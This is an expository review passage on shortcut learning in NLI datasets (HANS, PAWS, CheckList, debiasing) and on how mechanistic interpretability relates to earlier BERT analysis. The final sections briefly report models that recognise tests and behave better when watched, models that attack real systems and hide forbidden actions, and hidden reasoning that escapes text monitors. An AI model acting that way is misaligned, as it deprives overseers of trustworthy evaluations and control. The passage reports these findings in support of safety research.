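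Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a recurrent network. The hypothesis alone was enough to beat the most common label on six of them. On one of these, the network scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published system had scored 80.6. They measured how strongly a word *w* gives away a label *l* with

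$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

If "sleeping" occurred in 200 hypotheses and 160 of them were contradictions, the value would be 0.8, and a model could label four out of five of those hypotheses correctly from this word alone. Success without the premise is not always a flaw, because general knowledge also makes some hypotheses more likely than others.

These classifiers show that a shortcut is available, but not that better models use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into easy examples that their classifier got right and hard ones that it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. The gap suggests that this model used the same clues, although some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

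Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction. Newer datasets have similar flaws. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that looks only at how many words the two sentences share. The rule scored an F1 of 57.0 per cent before filtering, 54.1 on the normal version of the filtered data and 39.7 on the hard version.

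### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were using three rules about sentence structure. They built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for them:

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
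| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of those words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete unit in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MNLI favors these rules. Its training data has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could label them correctly with another shortcut, such as treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

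HANS has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each heuristic has ten templates, and it predicts the correct label for pairs from only five of them. McCoy and colleagues chose words that make every sentence plausible, because a model could reject an absurd sentence such as "The book read the student" without comparing it with "The student read the book." They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates need. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

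BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. These are its scores on HANS, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Heuristic | Pairs on which it is right | Pairs on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. It did best on pairs where a clause followed a word such as "if" or "unless", correctly labelling half of them as non-entailment. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models mostly did worse.

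People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers scored 76 per cent on HANS, against 92 per cent on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists scored 97 per cent on HANS. But the workers were about equally accurate whether the answer was entailment (75 per cent) or not (77 per cent), so these heuristics do not seem to explain their mistakes.

BERT can probably tell subjects from objects, since Goldberg had found that it usually matches verbs to the right subjects, even with other nouns in between. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI how to apply it to inference.

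### Choosing the argument with "not" in it

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason with a conclusion. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite. Here is one example, slightly reworded:

- **Claim:** Google's monopoly does no harm.
- **Reason:** Nobody is forced to search with Google.
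- **Correct warrant:** Rival search engines do not send their users to Google.
- **Alternative:** Every rival search engine sends its users to Google.

BERT-large's best run scored 77.0 per cent, close to the 79.8 per cent average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this surprising, since the task requires knowledge about the world that the examples do not supply. They looked for words that give away the answer and defined two measures for a cue *k*:

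$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\alpha_k}{n},\qquad \text{productivity}=\frac{\text{cases in which the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples and *αₖ* is the number in which only one of the two warrants contains *k*. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. Out of 1,000 examples, 640 would have "not" in only one warrant, and choosing that warrant would be right in about 390 of them.

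When BERT saw only the warrants, its best run still scored 71.2 per cent. Adding the reason raised this to 75.0, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2. Niven and Kao added these gains of about four and two points to the warrants-only score to account for BERT's 77 per cent on the full task. The sum is rough because it uses the best of 20 runs in each case and assumes that the gains are independent.

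Niven and Kao's balanced dataset is better evidence. For every example, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct warrant switched, so that "not" appears in the wrong warrant as often as in the right one. BERT's best run fell to 53.3 per cent and its average to 50.4, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes a model fine-tuned on these 1,210 examples, but the result does not show that BERT could not learn the task from better data.

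### Small changes to ordinary test questions

Quora's collection of question pairs, a common test of recognising paraphrases, had a similar gap. Only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs consist of exactly the same words in a different order, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created many more pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" They used a program to swap words of the same type and a language model to filter out unnatural results. They also produced reordered paraphrases of Wikipedia sentences by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair.

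BERT scored 90.5 per cent on Quora's own test but 33.5 per cent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 per cent of those pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would do almost as well.

PAWS and HANS each target suspected shortcuts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more general method, in which experts make small changes to existing test examples that usually change the right answer. An original example and its altered versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, including these four:

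| Task | Model | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Arithmetic questions about a text | A model built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching prepositional phrases | A parser built on ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the last task, "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Random guessing on each sentence would get both right 25 per cent of the time. The parser did worse because it rarely changed its choice when the words after the preposition changed. The altered examples were not always much harder for people. On film reviews, human accuracy was 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the altered versions, although on another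 task it fell by almost 7 points.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed ideas from software testing. Their tool, CheckList, generates simple examples of a particular ability, such as handling negation. It can also make changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another, or changes that should affect it in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. These are some of the failure rates for the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa:

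| Task | What the model should recognise | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "The food is not poor" is not negative | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Sentiment | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Duplicate questions | Eating before 10pm differs from eating after 10pm | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Duplicate questions | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | 65.8% | 98.6% |
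| Duplicate questions | "Biased" differs from "not biased" | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Duplicate questions | "Positive" means "not negative" | 81.6% | 88.6% |

BERT was 91.5 per cent accurate on ordinary film reviews that contain a negation. The last two rows also show that a perfect result can mislead. RoBERTa never confused "biased" with "not biased", but it also usually wrongly treated "positive" and "not negative" as different. It may have learned that two questions are different if only one of them contains "not".

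Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90 per cent of the tests with a negation at the end of the sentence. In question answering, a BERT-large model that scored 93.2 on SQuAD failed every question of the type "Who is not an actor?" It also relied on gender stereotypes. Given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1 per cent of the time, but it wrongly named the woman only 3.2 per cent of the time when the names were reversed.

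Ribeiro and colleagues compared their results with a probing study that read entity types from BERT's hidden states with 96.7 per cent accuracy. In their own tests, when they changed a person's name in one of two questions, BERT still called the questions duplicates in 35.1 per cent of cases. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of how a fine-tuned model will treat names.

Passing a challenge set does not prove that a model has the ability being tested, as Gardner and colleagues point out about contrast sets. The set covers only some of the possible variations, and a model may pass it by using a different shortcut.

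### Identical training with different results

The original HANS study fine-tuned BERT only once. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also made many of the same mistakes, since any two models agreed on 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. But on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Accuracy varied much less for the other heuristics.

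The ordinary test therefore doesn't show which of these models will fail. Comparing architectures using one run of each is also unreliable, because a 30-point difference on such examples could be due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that supports this. In that analysis, the models that used syntax and those that treated sentences as unordered bags of words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training loss separated by a barrier of higher loss.

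The few counterexamples in the training data explain much of the success that some models have. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that 727 of the roughly 393,000 examples in MNLI are non-entailment examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They removed increasing numbers of non-entailment examples with high word overlap and fine-tuned several models on the rest. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model, usually to about chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

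Pretraining evidently helps a model learn from rare examples, but the model still needs those examples. BERT-base with random initial weights scored 49.9 per cent on HANS even when trained on all the counterexamples, while the pretrained version scored 62.5. Rare examples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers commonly stop training as soon as the ordinary score levels off, which may leave the model more reliant on shortcuts than necessary.

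### Training against a known shortcut

One remedy, product-of-experts training, pairs the main model with a second model that knows only the shortcut. The second model might see only the hypothesis, for instance, or only the number of shared words. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) combines their predictions as

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

where *p* contains the main model's probabilities for the labels and *b* the biased model's. This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction is correct. Afterwards, the main model works alone.

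Take a pair of sentences with high word overlap and these invented probabilities:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Combined prediction | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. If the correct label is entailment, the main model alone would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, but the combined loss is 0.29. The biased model already favors that label, so the main model has little to learn from the example. If the correct label is contradiction, combining the models raises the loss from 1.39 to 2.08, so the counterexample has more influence than in ordinary training.

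The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If the shortcut's features *xᵇ* and the rest of the example *x*⁻ᵇ are independent once the label *c* is known, then

$$p(c\mid x)\propto\frac{p(c\mid x^{-b})\,p(c\mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

so the main model should learn *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ), the part of the answer that does not depend on the shortcut. Real sentences rarely meet this condition exactly. Word overlap is also useful evidence in many ordinary examples, which probably explains why this remedy tends to cost some accuracy on the original test.

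Product-of-experts training requires a model of the shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a classifier that is given only the hypothesis. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids specifying the shortcut by training a weak model on the full task, on the assumption that it will learn the easy patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically before training BERT-base with a product of experts. This raised accuracy from 9.5 to 54.3 per cent on the HANS pairs that the lexical overlap heuristic gets wrong, but the standard deviation between runs was almost 19 points.

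The table compares the gains and costs of several remedies:

| Remedy | Challenge set | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts with *UNMASK* | HANS: 52.4% to 63.8% | MNLI: 84.6% to 83.7% |
| Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS | HANS: about 54% to almost 100% | MNLI: 84.1% to 84.4% |
| Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs | PAWS: 33.5% to 85.0% | Quora: 90.5%, unchanged |
| RoBERTa-large instead of BERT-base | HANS: 62.5% to 77.1% | MNLI: 84.5% to 89.1% |
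| The same | PAWS: 36.1% to 39.5% | Quora: 90.8% to 89.0% |

Adding counterexamples appears to work by far the best, but the nearly perfect HANS score comes from training on different sentences built from the same 30 templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added data in the HANS study, BERT handled the withheld template for swapped subjects and objects perfectly. But it got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because the training data still included many passive examples labeled non-entailment, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

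They also tested BERT on a separate dataset of comparisons, in which the two sentences use the same words but the hypothesis does not follow. The added examples raised its accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent on long ones. Training on counterexamples therefore helps beyond the templates, though much less than the HANS score suggests. Researchers must also identify the shortcut and write or generate the examples.

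Using a larger pretrained model does not require knowing what the shortcut is, and on NLI it also improves the ordinary score. However, larger models need more computation, and the benefit is uneven, as results on PAWS show. Tu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100 per cent, while on PAWS they struggled to reach 90 per cent with almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are more complex and on average more than twice as long, so the 247 similar counterexamples in Quora's data were probably too few.

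### Prompted models

Newer decoders can perform NLI from an instruction, with few or no examples and no fine-tuning. They have less opportunity to learn the habits of MNLI's writers, but they could still tend to label a hypothesis as entailed when it repeats the premise's words.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on inferences that involve figurative language. The model did best on the datasets where premise and hypothesis overlap most, and the paper suggests that this overlap may explain some of the model's apparent understanding of metaphor. The evidence is only a correlation across datasets, which may also differ in difficulty. Unlike HANS, the comparison does not separate cases where overlap leads to the right answer from cases where it leads to the wrong one.

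HANS is still in use. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to test Llama-2-7B for the three heuristics. The model is fine-tuned on MNLI, as BERT was, so the experiment does not cover prompted models.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports that few results on ordinary NLI tests are available for decoders, because developers now publish scores on broader tests such as MMLU. It cites a study in which Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored about 67 per cent on MNLI when prompted, well below the 84.6 per cent of a fine-tuned BERT-base. BERT's higher score does not mean that it understands inference better, since fine-tuning also teaches a model the dataset's artefacts. Both decoders are also much weaker than the best current models.

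Dikaios and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that, when the prompt contained a single worked example, a feature as superficial as that example's label significantly affected most models' accuracy. An example of entailment generally worked best.

HANS would be of limited use for testing the strongest current models. Its sentences are all plausible, so it can't be used to detect whether a model accepts a conclusion merely because the conclusion is familiar. The dataset has also been public since 2019, so a recent model may have seen it in training. Generating new sentences from the same templates would not fully solve this problem, because BERT reached its nearly perfect score after training on sentences generated that way.

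## What mechanistic interpretability rediscovered and what it added

Several of the methods and findings described so far have two names because two groups of researchers worked on them. One group came from language research and published at language conferences. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, started with image models and turned to language in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the two groups came to study the same subject while knowing little about each other.

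### From image models to transformers

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he and other researchers at OpenAI were publishing a series of articles on circuits. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together carry out one step of a computation, such as recognising a shape. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which were then the usual way to explain an image classifier. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer, but several studies had cast doubt on them.

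The contrast made little sense in language research, where researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods but mostly studied hidden states, attention weights and neurons. The wider field of machine learning paid them little attention. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences.

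GPT-3 and its successors then drew many researchers to language models. Members of Olah's group moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 they began applying their approach to transformers. They compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Their approach had been new in vision, but in language it continued the work of an existing field.

Many of the newcomers came to the field from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on company blogs, in chat groups, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI risk. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers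 therefore didn't know that this community existed. Newcomers often learned from guides whose reading on language models starts in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work on BERT.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the word. The table applies them to two studies from earlier sections, the mediation analysis of GPT-2 by Vig and colleagues and the structural probe by Hewitt and Manning:

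| Meaning | Mediation analysis | Structural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the network | yes | no |
| Broad technical: studies the inside of a model in any way | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | no | no |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research | yes | yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical meaning, under which an explanation has to cover the whole path from input to output. The usual account of induction heads would fail this test because it explains how a model finds the token to copy, but not how it detects that a sequence is repeating.

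In practice, the label "mechanistic" has often depended on who did the work. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, wrote in a 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the fact-editing method ROME, though he credited patching to the paper that introduced ROME. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network. The original contrast with saliency maps has faded, since mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution too.

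### Complaints about reinvention

When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov objected that a paper on controlling models through their hidden states ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. These posts are good evidence of frustration, but not of how common the problem was.

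Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case from inside the community in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum. He had often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. Casper gives several examples of what he thinks resulted:

- **Superposition:** A 2016 paper had already used this word, along with "polysemous", for the vectors of words with several meanings. A larger literature had studied a similar problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement". Olah's group mentioned that literature in 2020 without citing any of it, though a related paper in 2022 discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.
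- **Contrast-consistent search:** This 2022 method trains a classifier on a model's activations for paired true and false statements, to detect when the model's output is dishonest. Casper considers it a form of probing, but the paper that introduced it did not discuss the probing literature.

A reader said that causal scrubbing, a way of testing hypotheses about a network's computations, might duplicate Geiger and colleagues' work on causal abstraction.

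Other readers disagreed. One argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Another objected to Casper's claim that reverse-engineering a network amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. The second reader agreed that researchers might learn from program synthesis but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the similarity between the two.

If two groups independently reach the same result on different models, the second study is a useful replication, even if nobody planned it as one. But a group that reinvents probes without reading the earlier work on them also has to rediscover why a high probe score can be misleading.

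### Repetition, explanation and new results

"Rediscovery" can also mean different things. Researchers may repeat a known result without crediting it, or they may explain how a network produces it. They may also find something new about a familiar part of the network. These pairs come from earlier sections:

| Earlier work | Later work | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Vig's and Geiger's groups copy activations between runs (2020) | Nanda's guide credits activation patching to ROME (2022) | Known method, wrong credit |
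| BERT's heads put surplus attention on SEP (2019) | Attention sinks in Llama-2 (2023) | Repeated, with the first studies uncited |
| Some heads in BERT attend to the previous token (2019) | Such heads supply information to induction heads (2022) | Explained by a mechanism |
| BERT fills in missing facts (2019) | Causal tracing follows a fact through GPT-2 (2022) | Partly explained |
| Single heads in BERT follow grammatical relations (2019) | 26 heads in GPT-2 work together to supply a name (2022) | New |

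Researchers outside mechanistic interpretability also overlooked work on BERT. Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks, did so while trying to make long conversations more efficient to run.

Mechanistic interpretability explained what previous-token heads are for, whereas Clark and colleagues had observed only where they attend. Its explanation of factual recall is less complete, because the layers that causal tracing identifies are not reliably the best ones to edit.

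The 26-head circuit is new because it describes how heads influence one another. Later research suggests that parts of the circuit are also useful for other tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey, describes a study in which tasks with a similar structure shared many heads. The survey concludes that models probably combine reusable steps, such as detecting a repeated word, with task-specific heads.

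### Larger models, more people and old mistakes

Defenders of the newer field can also point to its different aims. Most research on BERT started from categories that linguists had defined and asked whether the model represented them. Mechanistic researchers wanted to recover a model's algorithm, whatever its parts turned out to be, and hoped to use it to judge whether the model was safe.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers worked at the companies that built the largest models and could examine systems that outsiders could not download. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found that text in different languages activates some circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are specific to each language and others that the languages share. According to the July survey, the shared portion increases with model size.

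The field also brought people and money. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and note that charities connected with effective altruism have given millions in grants. Many language researchers have since adopted the label "mechanistic".

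But mechanistic interpretability researchers also repeated old mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders share some of the weaknesses of probes, including that finding a feature doesn't show the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, still lists as a problem that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

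Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they would have progressed much faster if they had tested the method on concrete tasks. They had been mostly wrong to expect that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of data. Researchers who probed language models had learned a similar lesson by 2019, when experiments with untrained networks and random labels showed that a good score could mean little by itself.

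### How far the research influenced other work

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined whether all this analysis has helped language researchers build better models. They collected the papers from two leading language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, and built a network of 185,384 papers linked by citations. They also surveyed 138 people, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability.

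The interpretability and analysis category is broad, covering most research on BERT as well as studies of how robust models are. Papers in this category received most of their citations from outside it. Among papers from the 2023 conferences, a random interpretability paper would have more citations than a random machine translation paper 57.1 per cent of the time. Of the respondents who worked on other subjects, 60 per cent said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65 per cent said it had changed their view of what models can do.

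The influence on the most important models and methods was weaker. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods. Based on an automatic classification of citations, interpretability research had strongly influenced 22 of them, and the other 28 cited it only in passing or not at all. Most survey respondents thought that progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability research. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its influence lower than outsiders did.

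These results suggest that interpretability changed how language researchers think and what they study, but did not drive the main advances. The study can't show which of the two communities had more influence, because its starting set excluded blogs, forums and machine learning conferences, where much of the mechanistic work appeared.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who worked with Geiger on interchange interventions, gives examples of the field's practical benefits. He notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and he credits research on outliers and attention sinks with several fundamental improvements. He found no comparable success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, for instance, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the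 public knows, no circuit analysis helped to explain or fix it.

### Giving up on a complete explanation

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for disabled parts, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team now chooses projects by whether they help with a specific safety problem, though it does not think all ambitious work should stop.

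Their main example is close to the kind of success that Potts had been missing four months earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues now recommend trying simple methods first, including probes.

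Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons include new needs as well as the difficulty of producing a complete account. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know which internal states led to this behaviour.

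Research on BERT had met some of the same obstacles. Pruning studies showed that removing attention heads one at a time reveals little about what each one does, and Geiger and colleagues found that BERT only partly matched a simple algorithm for negation. By 2022, critics of neuron studies were arguing that a large model cannot be reduced to the sum of its parts.

These obstacles hurt BERTology less because few of its studies had promised a complete explanation. Most examined one property or one component, and a partial answer could still be useful. The July survey takes a similar approach to newer models. It argues that models do more than memorise word sequences, because they have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical tasks. But these mechanisms depend on word frequency, involve many parts of the network, and are only partly understood. The survey also warns linguists that patching a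 circuit in one type of sentence does not show that the model has a general rule. Researchers need to repeat the test with other words, sentence structures and distracting nouns.

A linguist can learn whether a model distinguishes subjects from objects without knowing what the rest of the network does. Proving that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive would require a much more complete account of the network, which neither BERTology nor mechanistic interpretability has produced.
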